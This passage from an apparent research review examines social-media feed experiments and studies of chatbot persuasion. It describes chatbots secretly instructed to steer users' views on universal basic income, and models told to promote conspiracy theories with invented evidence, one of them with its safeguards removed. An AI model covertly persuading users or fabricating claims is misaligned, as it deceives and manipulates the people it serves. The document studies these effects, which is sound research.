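The totals also depend on a comparison that is rare in the data. The 280,000 votes are an estimate of the difference between all of a person's close friends receiving the message with pictures and none receiving it. But in 2010, 98% of users got that message, so a person with ten close friends usually had nine or ten who received it. To extrapolate from these small differences to all versus none, the researchers had to assume that each friend adds the same amount. The true total is higher if the first friend's reminder matters most, and could be lower if people act only once many friends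 have mentioned the election.

The 340,000 extra votes in 2010 were about 0.14% of the voting-age population. Bond and colleagues point out that George Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. But the extra votes in 2010 were spread across the country, and they may have changed no result if the message mobilized both parties' supporters equally. Similarly, a small shift in belief across a large population can mean that many people changed their minds, but the consequences depend on who changed and in which direction.

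### Hiding toxic posts

A feed can affect untreated people by changing what treated people write. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. After a two-week baseline, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. It hid about 7% of what the platforms would have shown this group in the browser, and the remaining posts and comments were on average 73% less toxic than those shown to the control group.

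The treated users' own posts and comments became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, or 0.13 SD on each. Toxicity did not change significantly on YouTube. The effect was stronger among people who had seen more toxic content during the baseline.

The researchers describe toxicity as contagious, but people with nothing rude to reply to may write fewer rude replies without becoming more polite. A final survey found no significant change in how toxic people considered a set of sample posts, but only about half of the participants took it, so it could have missed a change.

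The 742 participants were scattered among hundreds of millions of users, so probably few of their contacts were in the study. That kept the control group nearly free of interference, but the experiment therefore measured only the direct effect. A rough calculation suggests how much a wider rollout might add. If a 73% fall in the toxicity people see makes their Twitter posts 25% less toxic, and the relationship is proportional, an untreated user whose whole feed came from treated users would see 25% less toxicity and write posts about 9% less toxic.

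Two much larger experiments found no such effect. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials, each with 100,000 users, on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names. The first filter acted on a comment only after another user had reported it, and cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The second scored posts as soon as they appeared, and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Users did not write significantly fewer offensive posts or comments in either trial.

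The results may differ because offensive writing is rare on Nextdoor. In the first trial, the average user wrote about 0.012 offensive comments in the month after enrolling. Grüning and Katsaros say their trials could reliably detect effects of 0.02 SD, but for this outcome 0.02 SD is roughly half the average. The trials could therefore have missed a 25% fall like the one on Twitter. They are stronger evidence that filtering doesn't change how often people visit or how much they read, since visiting and reading are common.

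How much users pass on also depends on how long they stay. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), another large experiment, users shared fewer toxic posts, more because they viewed fewer posts than because they were less likely to share toxic ones. A change that drives people off a platform can therefore reduce what their contacts see, even if it hardly changes how they behave while they are there.

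### Effects that reach both arms

Some effects of a ranking system reach treated and control users alike, so comparing the two groups can't reveal those effects, however carefully researchers assign the feeds. In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the information available to everyone.

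Suppose authors who compete for engagement write 20 angry posts in every hundred, but would write only 12 without ranking. The ranked feed favours angry posts, so it shows readers 25 per hundred, while the chronological feed shows 20. Abolishing ranking for everyone would eventually lower the figure to 12. An experiment that switches a few thousand readers to the chronological feed measures only the drop from 25 to 20, because no author changes style in response to so few readers. The experiments on Facebook and X both have this limitation.

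Clementson uses this argument to explain how the supply of misinformation can pose serious risks even though findings about short-term persuasion are mixed. Munger, in the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, goes further and argues that audience feedback on producers is by far the largest effect of social media. That conclusion comes from a supply-and-demand model, and the feed experiments can neither confirm nor refute it. Facebook's experiment with comment boxes showed that people post slightly more when they get more feedback, but it didn't measure whether the feedback changed the opinions they expressed. Researchers could test this by randomizing how much engagement people receive for different kinds of post and tracking what they write next.

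The recommender can also carry effects from one group to the other. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep, but only in the rankings for a random tenth of users. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and both stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. The study attributes this to the recommender learning from people's reactions that some of them liked celebrity content, and continuing to show it to them.

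Only 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole increase, each additional person who received one must have added time equal to about 13% of an average user's daily use. A lasting change in the feed could explain an effect that large more easily than a reminder video of under thirty seconds.

If a platform uses one model for everyone, the model may apply what it learns from treated users to similar people in the control group. Suppose treated users who like gardening click on anti-vaccine posts. The model may then start recommending those posts to gardeners in the control group, making the two groups' feeds more alike. A platform could prevent this by training a separate model on each group's data. But a model trained on a small group has less data, so it may not behave like the one that would serve everyone after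 a full launch.

People can also repeat a chatbot's claims to others. Suppose a conversation lowers Ian's distrust of a vaccine by 3 points, and he then lowers the distrust of two colleagues by 1 point each. The conversation has produced 5 points of change in all, but an experiment that surveys only Ian will record 3. If the colleagues are in the control group, the drop in their distrust shrinks the measured effect further. They may not know that the claim came from a chatbot, so asking them about their own chatbot use wouldn't reveal the problem.

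### Assigning whole communities

In *cluster randomization*, researchers assign whole groups, such as towns, schools or densely connected parts of a network, to the same condition. Most of Ian's contacts then have the same feed as he does, so the comparison includes much of the indirect effect.

In the earlier example, suppose 70% of each person's contacts belong to the same cluster, and half of the clusters get the new feed. Then 85% of a treated user's contacts have the new feed (the 70% plus half of the other 30%), compared with 15% of a control user's contacts. The difference between the arms is therefore 0.03 + 0.04 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.058 SD.

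| Assignment | Difference between arms | Shortfall from the true 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person separately | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| Clusters containing 50% of contacts | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| Clusters containing 70% of contacts | 0.058 | 0.012 |
| Clusters containing 90% of contacts | 0.066 | 0.004 |
| Clusters containing all contacts | 0.070 | 0 |

Randomizing by cluster makes the estimate noisier. People in the same town read the same local news and tend to resemble each other, so a thousand of them provide much less information than a thousand strangers. Homophily makes clustering possible, because similar people form dense groups, but it also makes those groups differ from one another before the experiment starts. Larger clusters contain more of each person's contacts, but there are fewer of them to compare.

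Whether the reduction in bias from clustering is worth the added chance error depends on the size of the indirect effect. Suppose the indirect effect is 0.04 SD, and chance typically moves the estimate by 0.01 SD with individual assignment and 0.03 SD with clusters that contain 70% of contacts. Combining bias and chance error (as the square root of the sum of their squares) gives a typical error of 0.041 for individual assignment and 0.032 for clusters, so clusters are better. If the indirect effect were 0.01, the typical errors would be 0.014 and 0.030, and individual assignment would be better. More participants reduce the chance error in both designs but not the bias, so clustering becomes more attractive in larger studies, provided that the extra participants come from new clusters.

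Researchers can define clusters without a complete map of the network if they know roughly which groups contain most of the ties that matter. They have to define them before the experiment, since a new feed may change who follows whom. The voting experiments suggest that close friends matter most, so a cluster that contains 70% of people's Facebook friends but 90% of their close friends may perform better than expected from the 70% figure alone. Clusters based on online ties can miss influential people, such as a sister who isn't on the platform.

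Researchers can also vary the share of people treated in each cluster, for example by giving the feed to nobody in some towns and to a random half of residents in others. In the example, if people's contacts all lived in their own town, untreated people in the half-treated towns would shift by 0.02 SD compared with people in the untreated towns. This difference measures the indirect effect separately from the direct one.

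### Exposure mappings

An *exposure mapping* is a rule that summarizes each person's situation based on everyone's assignments. One rule might sort people by whether they have the new feed and whether more than half of their close friends have it, which gives four categories. Researchers can then compare people in different categories even if they assigned the feed person by person.

The categories aren't equally likely for everyone. With coin-flip assignment, someone with one friend has a 50% chance that all of their friends get the feed, while someone with ten friends has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Comparing people whose friends are all treated with everyone else would therefore partly compare people who have few friends with people who have many. Weighting each person by the inverse of their category's probability, as with a ranker's logs, can correct this, but the few people with large weights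 make the estimate imprecise. Cluster randomization also helps, since it makes it much more likely that all of a person's friends get the same feed.

An exposure mapping requires more knowledge of the network than clustering does. Researchers must know each person's ties, which ties matter, how several friends' influences combine and how far an effect can spread. In the 2010 voting experiment, giving all 149 friends equal weight would have averaged the influence of ten close friends over the whole list, lowering the estimate from 0.224 points per friend to about 0.015.

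Bond and colleagues found that the message also led close friends of close friends to click the "I Voted" button. A rule that considered only immediate friends would classify some of these people as unexposed. Bhadra and Schweinberger show that the problem is general, because if contagion can continue from friend to friend without limit, the assumption that only a person's immediate contacts matter is false.

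Neither design accounts for authors who write for a national audience. A new feed in half of the towns in Ohio would hardly change which of their posts do well, and readers in every town would see what they wrote. To measure how a feed changes what these authors write, a platform would have to assign whole countries or language communities, and there are few of those to compare.

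## Chatbot persuasion in assigned conversations and in ordinary use

In some ways chatbots are easier to experiment on than feeds. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, so changing it for half its users doesn't push anyone else's posts up or down. Researchers can also decide what it argues by adding a few lines to its *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The difficulty is getting people to talk with it about the subject under study. Researchers have handled this in two ways, which measure different things.

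### Two effects of a persuasive chatbot

Suppose a company instructs its chatbot to argue that a vaccine is safe. Researchers could pay some people to discuss the vaccine with it for ten minutes and others to discuss gardening, then compare the two groups. This measures the effect of one persuasive conversation on people who had it because a researcher asked them to.

Alternatively, the researchers could give half of the chatbot's users the persuasive version and half the ordinary one, let everyone talk about whatever they like, and survey them all two months later. This measures the effect of a persuasive chatbot on people who use it as they wish. If 10% of users ever mention vaccines, and the chatbot lowers their distrust by 5 points, average distrust falls by half a point:

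effect in ordinary use = share of users who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it.

The second factor may differ from the effect of the paid conversation. Someone who brings up vaccines unprompted may have firmer views than someone who is paid to discuss them. A chatbot that has to fit its argument into a conversation about travel may also have room for only a sentence or two.

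Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't measure the effect of one conversation about the vaccine, or of a change to the chatbot's system prompt. If heavy users trust the vaccine more, they may have been more trusting of new technology all along. Even if the two groups were otherwise identical, they would be using the same chatbot with the same system prompt, so the gap between them would reflect more use compared with less, and much of that use would be for recipes and spreadsheets.

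### Conversations that researchers arrange

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the largest experiments with assigned conversations, testing 19 language models on 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number at more than 42,000, so many people may have taken part more than once.

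Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position. People who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. Telling the model about the participant's views or background added only about 0.4 points.

Much of a chatbot's persuasive effect doesn't require a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message, which moved them by 6.1 points if GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 if GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved people by a further 2.9 and 3.6 points, respectively, so the message had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

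In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, as described in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the researchers asked 2,306 people how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each person a chatbot that argued for one of the two. A chatbot arguing for the participant's preferred candidate slightly strengthened that preference, and one arguing for the other candidate had a larger effect.

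Waldron (2026), who describes both teams' work in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that opposition voters shifted by 10 percentage points or more in many cases. The American shifts were smaller, at almost 4 points for one side's voters and about 2.3 for the other's, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. One likely reason is that most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump.

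### Compared with human persuaders

These experiments compare a persuasive conversation with none, but a campaign that already employs canvassers needs to know how a chatbot compares with them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly matched participants with a human persuader or one of several recent models, without telling them which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each type of human persuader shifted attitudes, in points on a 0–100 scale, and how much further the AI shifted them.

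| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. On that basis, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points.)

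The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. None of the 275 humans in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average effect.

The result applies to strangers exchanging text. The experiment prevented people from pasting in prepared answers, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A doctor texting a patient who trusts them might be much more persuasive than any of these groups.

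Chatbots can also be compared with advertisements. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds and found that they had almost exactly the same effect. A campaign that replaced those videos with the chatbot would therefore have gained almost nothing per person reached, even though the chatbot changed minds compared with no persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested later models against campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative.

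A changed attitude doesn't always lead to action, so some experiments measured what people did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, found that conversations with AI had sizable effects on political behaviour. The actions studied included signing a real petition with a name and email address. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study as evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political action.

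In their final experiment, they asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

### More claims and less accuracy

The AI's advantage over the experts seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, to about the same as the coached debaters' effect (difference 0.0, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6).

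The limit also cut the number of factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, with AI and human persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers randomly assigned the limit, which provides strong evidence that the volume of text matters. The evidence that the number of claims matters is weaker, because nobody randomized it separately from the length and speed of the replies.

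In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomized the strategy a model used. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the person's own moral values worked less well.

The same instruction made some models less accurate. A fact-checking model rated 62% of claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o as accurate, down from 78% under other strategies. For GPT-4.5, the share rated accurate fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. With the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

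The false claims in these conversations appear to be a by-product of a model producing many claims quickly, rather than what makes the conversations persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, the share of its claims that were inaccurate rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. However, a 2.5-point rise is a weak test of how persuasive lying can be.

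If that is right, a company could make its chatbot more truthful without making it much less persuasive. But users probably won't pressure it to do so. In the study of expert persuaders, the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether participants thought their partner had made things up. The errors may also favour one side. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although every chatbot had instructions to stick to facts.

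### How long the effects last

The effects faded in every experiment that followed people up.

| Experiment | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), GPT-4o | about 9 points | about 3 to 4 points | 36–42% | one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% | 5–10 months |
| The same study, human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% | 5–10 months |

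News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that a third of the effect in the American experiment by Lin and colleagues remained after a month. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later.

Some participants may have changed their answers because they could tell what the researchers hoped to find. That can't easily explain an effect still present months later, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, but it could explain some of the part of the effect that faded. The remaining effect of 1.9 points is also uncertain (0.4 to 3.3), but it came from only one or a few conversations, and nobody in these experiments kept talking with a persuasive chatbot over the following months.

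### A persuasive chatbot in ordinary use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave people a chatbot they could use for anything. They built their own platform, with web search, voice and a phone version, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of the 4,423 who enrolled, 3,160 went on to the main experiment after using the platform for about four weeks to get used to it. Participants could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot.

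On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

- 1,422 people got a chatbot with instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment from the government to everyone. This was the covert group.
- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of a survey.

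The chatbot had covert instructions to watch for conversations that already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation. It could then explain what universal basic income (UBI) was and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If someone asked how to prepare for losing a job to automation, for example, the chatbot might mention UBI as one idea under discussion and say why it was a good or a bad one. If there was no natural opening, the chatbot was to leave UBI out.

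About 81% of each group responded to the final survey, which asked three questions about UBI before and after a short built-in conversation. The third group had the openly persuasive conversation, while the other two groups talked about their impressions of autumn. To measure the covert chatbot's effect, the researchers compared the answers that the first group gave before this conversation with those that the other two groups gave before it.

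| | Shift in attitudes to UBI (SD) | 95% confidence interval | Shift in support for $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks with the covert chatbot | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.069 | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero. Velez and colleagues had planned a one-sided test, which is a test only for movement toward the chatbot's position, and it gave a p-value of 0.025. The seven weekly surveys, which used one of the three questions, showed no significant effect and no sign of growth. But the covert effect was clearly much smaller than the overt effect of 0.36. Even the top of its interval, 0.069, is less than a fifth of that.

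The overt conversation therefore persuaded these voters, as it does participants in other survey experiments, so stubbornness can't explain the small covert effect. Similar conversations had a larger effect on participants in an earlier test on the recruitment site Prolific, shifting them by 0.56 SD with one model and 0.82 SD with another. Results from paid survey panels may overstate how much even an openly persuasive conversation would move voters in general.

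### Receiving a message and accepting it

Velez and colleagues explain the gap using the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and then accepting it. Everyone in a survey experiment receives the message, but only 60% of people in the covert group had even one conversation that mentioned UBI.

The researchers had expected nearly all users to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another eleven weeks.

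The chatbot didn't always argue for the intended side when it mentioned the topic. When it was supposed to argue against UBI, it often began by acknowledging UBI's benefits. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group made them 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued for the intended side.

The covert chatbot's effect was roughly a tenth of the overt conversation's, both because only 51% of people received its argument and because the argument had a weaker effect on those who did. If it had affected that 51% as much as the overt conversation did, and the rest not at all, the average shift would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, more than five times the actual 0.034 SD. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 (the Wald ratio) gives an effect on compliers of about 0.068 SD, with a confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.136. People who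 never received the argument therefore account for a factor of about two in the gap, and the weaker effect on those who did accounts for a factor of about five.

(The 0.068 figure relies on the exclusion condition. If mentions that didn't argue the intended side also moved people that way, the true effect on compliers is smaller.)

The covert effect may have been weaker because the argument was shorter. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. Participants may also have forgotten the covert mentions, which might have come weeks before the survey, while the overt conversation's effect was measured within minutes.

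An earlier test on the same platform gives some idea of how quickly such effects fade. Over nine days in July, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed it to argue to a random half that social media is good for mental health, and instructed it to give the rest both sides. The persuasive version shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD at the time, 0.10 SD three weeks later and 0.03 SD about nine weeks after the instructions ended, when the effect was no longer statistically significant. The test also shows that a chatbot can persuade people covertly when they have a reason to discuss the subject.

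If the effect of the overt UBI conversation faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.21 SD after three weeks. If 51% of people received a message that strong, the average would still shift by 0.11 SD, about three times the covert chatbot's effect. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The mentions were also short and made in passing, which probably contributed.

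Repeating the brief arguments doesn't seem to have made them more persuasive. The researchers replayed each participant's pre-experiment conversations on the platform with the covert instructions to predict how often the chatbot would find an opening to argue its side. In the third of participants with the most predicted openings, the chatbot argued its side 1.87 times on average, compared with 0.78 times in the lowest third, but the effect on attitudes was no larger.

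The predictions used only conversations from before the treatment, so the treatment couldn't have influenced them. Comparing the covert group with the others within each third is therefore fair. But people who often talk about jobs and money may already have thought more about policies like UBI, which would make them harder to persuade. That resistance might have hidden an effect of the extra mentions. The difference was also only about one mention per person, which makes any effect harder to detect.

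### Why recent exposure doesn't show a causal pattern

The effect looked larger among people who had recently given the chatbot an opening to bring up UBI. The covert instructions were associated with a shift of 0.099 SD among the 24% of respondents whose conversations included such an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, 0.059 SD among those with one in the previous seven days, and 0.034 SD among all respondents. This pattern could mean that covert persuasion works well for a day and then wears off, but it doesn't establish that.

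Velez and colleagues warn against reading these figures as causal, because people's own behaviour during the experiment determined who was in each group. Suppose 100 people in the covert group and 100 in the control group normally ask about money every day, and half of each hundred like UBI. The chatbot argues for UBI to the covert group. This changes nobody's mind, but it annoys 20 of the people who dislike UBI, and they stop asking about money. The covert group then has 80 people with a recent opening, of whom 50 (62.5%) like UBI, compared with 50% in the control group. The researchers would find an apparent effect among people with recent openings, even though the chatbot had persuaded nobody.

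In the real experiment, people in the covert group had about as many conversations with openings as the others, roughly 18 each. This makes such a large change in behaviour unlikely, but a different mix of people could still produce a similar number of openings.

A second problem would remain even if the instructions had no influence on what people talked about. Those who discussed jobs or money the day before the survey probably differ from those who last did so a month earlier. The first group may use the chatbot more, or may be worried about losing their jobs and more open to new ideas about income. The larger effect could then come from these differences, even if the persuasion never fades.

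Fading is still a plausible explanation, given the social media test and the follow-ups of survey experiments. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks after the first, but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. Their experiment therefore provides no evidence on how long either the covert or the overt effect on attitudes to UBI lasts.

### Whether a company could do better

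The experiment tested one issue, which the researchers chose partly because few people have firm views on it and politicians from both parties have supported similar ideas. They expect even smaller effects on more divisive questions. Lin and colleagues' results fit this expectation, since American voters moved less than voters elsewhere, even in conversations devoted to the candidates. But people are more likely to raise a subject that is in the news. A company could also push a general political outlook across many subjects, which would give it more chances to influence users but also give auditors more chances to notice.

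The instructions were deliberately restrained, which is perhaps the strongest reason to think a company could persuade people more. It could have its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue at greater length. It could also train the model to persuade instead of relying on a system prompt, or change which sources the chatbot uses when it searches the web. Velez and colleagues tested none of these. Also, only 28% of participants chose the stronger of the platform's two models even once during the eight weeks, though it had persuaded people more in the test on Prolific.

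Velez and colleagues reply that stronger persuasion would be easier to detect and would drive users away. Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased (0.12 SD) and more inclined to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it (0.11 SD each). People who think a chatbot is politically biased are also harder for it to persuade, as indicated by the title of DiGiuseppe and Robison's 2026 paper, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*.

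But the covert group didn't use the chatbot significantly less during the eight weeks or trust it less. So the evidence that persuasion drives users away is what people said they would do. People might find it harder to leave a chatbot that holds years of their conversations than one they had used for three months. The participants had also been warned that they might see persuasive material, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

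Payment probably increased exposure. Participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, and the covert group had about 65 conversations per person over the period. Some people may have started conversations just to reach ten, and read the answers less carefully than if they had asked questions of their own. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters the researchers emailed took part, so participants' habits may be unusual in other ways too.

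Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone may spend using a chatbot, and nearly half of the people who ever encountered UBI first saw it mentioned in the last three weeks. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of a hundred brief mentions over several years. The combined effect could become substantial if a little of each mention's effect lasts, but it may never grow if each one fades before the next mention.

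Finally, the participants were scattered among millions of voters, so the experiment does not measure the indirect effects that could follow if a company changed its chatbot for everyone.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. Velez and colleagues report that about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% (some 25 conversations) asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Figures from the researchers' own platform are similarly low.

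| Subject | Share of conversations on the platform |
|---|---|
| Everyday money and work | 4.5% |
| Economic problems | 1.8% |
| The 2026 midterm elections | 0.7% |
| The war in Iran | 0.7% |
| Immigration | 0.3% |
| Abortion | 0.04% |

A small share of conversations can still involve a larger share of people. Suppose every user has 65 conversations in eight weeks, as participants in the covert group did, and each conversation has a 0.51% chance of being about elections. Then 28% of users would have at least one conversation about elections (1 − 0.9949⁶⁵). The real share is probably lower, because politically interested people will tend to have several of these conversations each. Velez and colleagues add that these people's views are often the hardest to change.

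The total number of conversations also matters. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week. If 100 million people had eight conversations each in a week, and 0.51% of those were about elections, there would be about 4 million election conversations that week. To arrange that many, a campaign would have to find willing people and hold their attention.

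Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. That is a smaller saving than one might expect from a machine that can talk with everyone at once. The argument applies best to campaigns and other outsiders, because the company that runs a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, although users in the eight-week experiment mostly talked to the chatbot about other things.

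A shift in political views as large as the 21 points from the overt conversation would be obvious in opinion polls if it happened across a whole country. But the covert chatbot's estimated effect on support for the monthly payment was 1 percentage point. To detect a change of that size reliably, pollsters would need to survey about 40,000 people before it and another 40,000 after it, and they still wouldn't know whether chatbots had caused it. Polls also couldn't detect the effect of a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view, as this one did, because people would move in opposite directions and the average would hardly change. The absence of a visible shift in polls therefore counts against the idea that chatbots have the effects found in survey experiments on everyone who uses them, but not against effects as small as the one in the field experiment.

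## When a change of belief counts as harm

An experiment can show that a chatbot raised people's belief in a claim by 12 points without showing that it harmed them. The claim might be true, or the chatbot might have given them good reasons to believe it. To call the change harmful, researchers also need to choose a standard of harm, which determines what they have to record.

### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

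The four experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) are a good test for any such standard. Each of 3,996 American adults named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers randomly instructed the chatbot to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence.

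| Experiment and model | Change in belief when the chatbot promoted the theory | Change when it debunked the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, so belief fell by 14.0 points.

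Both groups had a persuasive conversation, so there was no neutral control group. But earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted with an AI about something else. Because participants were randomly assigned, the gap between the two groups (about 26 points in the first experiment) is a fair measure of the effect of promoting a theory instead of debunking it.

In the first experiment, people rated the arguments of the chatbot that misled them higher than those of the debunking chatbot (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also found the misleading chatbot more collaborative and about equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The second experiment gave similar ratings. However, a combined rating pooled across all four experiments favoured the debunking chatbot by 0.23 SD, which is hard to reconcile with these results unless the later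 experiments favoured it strongly.

Afterwards, the researchers told the misled participants that the chatbot might have used false claims, and a second chatbot rebutted those claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. Correction therefore works when it comes within minutes and addresses the specific claims. Someone whom a chatbot misleads at home may never receive a correction, and these experiments didn't test how long the initial rise in belief or the later fall lasts.

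The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of promotion by more than half. In the roughly 15% of these conversations where the model didn't argue for the theory, belief fell by 14.4 points, which implies a rise of roughly 8 points when it did. The researchers recruited the second and third groups separately, so this comparison isn't randomized, and the third group was about 11 years younger on average. But debunking worked about as well in both groups, so the age difference is an unlikely explanation for the smaller effect.

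### Five standards and their weaknesses

| Standard | What a study has to record |
|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy | Whether the belief is true, and how confident people are in it before and after |
| Manipulation | What the system told people, what it left out and what its operator wanted |
| Undisclosed steering | The system's instructions or ranking goal, and what users knew about them |
| Damage to the person | Later health, spending, relationships and regrets |
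| Damage to collective decisions | What people tell others, how they vote and how opinion varies across the population |

Loss of accuracy is the easiest of these standards to apply to conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues used an automated fact-checker, which classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The main objection to the standard is that many political opinions, such as support for a universal basic income, are neither true nor false. It can also mislead when applied to the experiments themselves. After the correction, people were more sceptical of a mostly false set of theories than at the start, so a researcher who compared only the first and last ratings would reach the odd conclusion that people had benefited from being lied to and then corrected.

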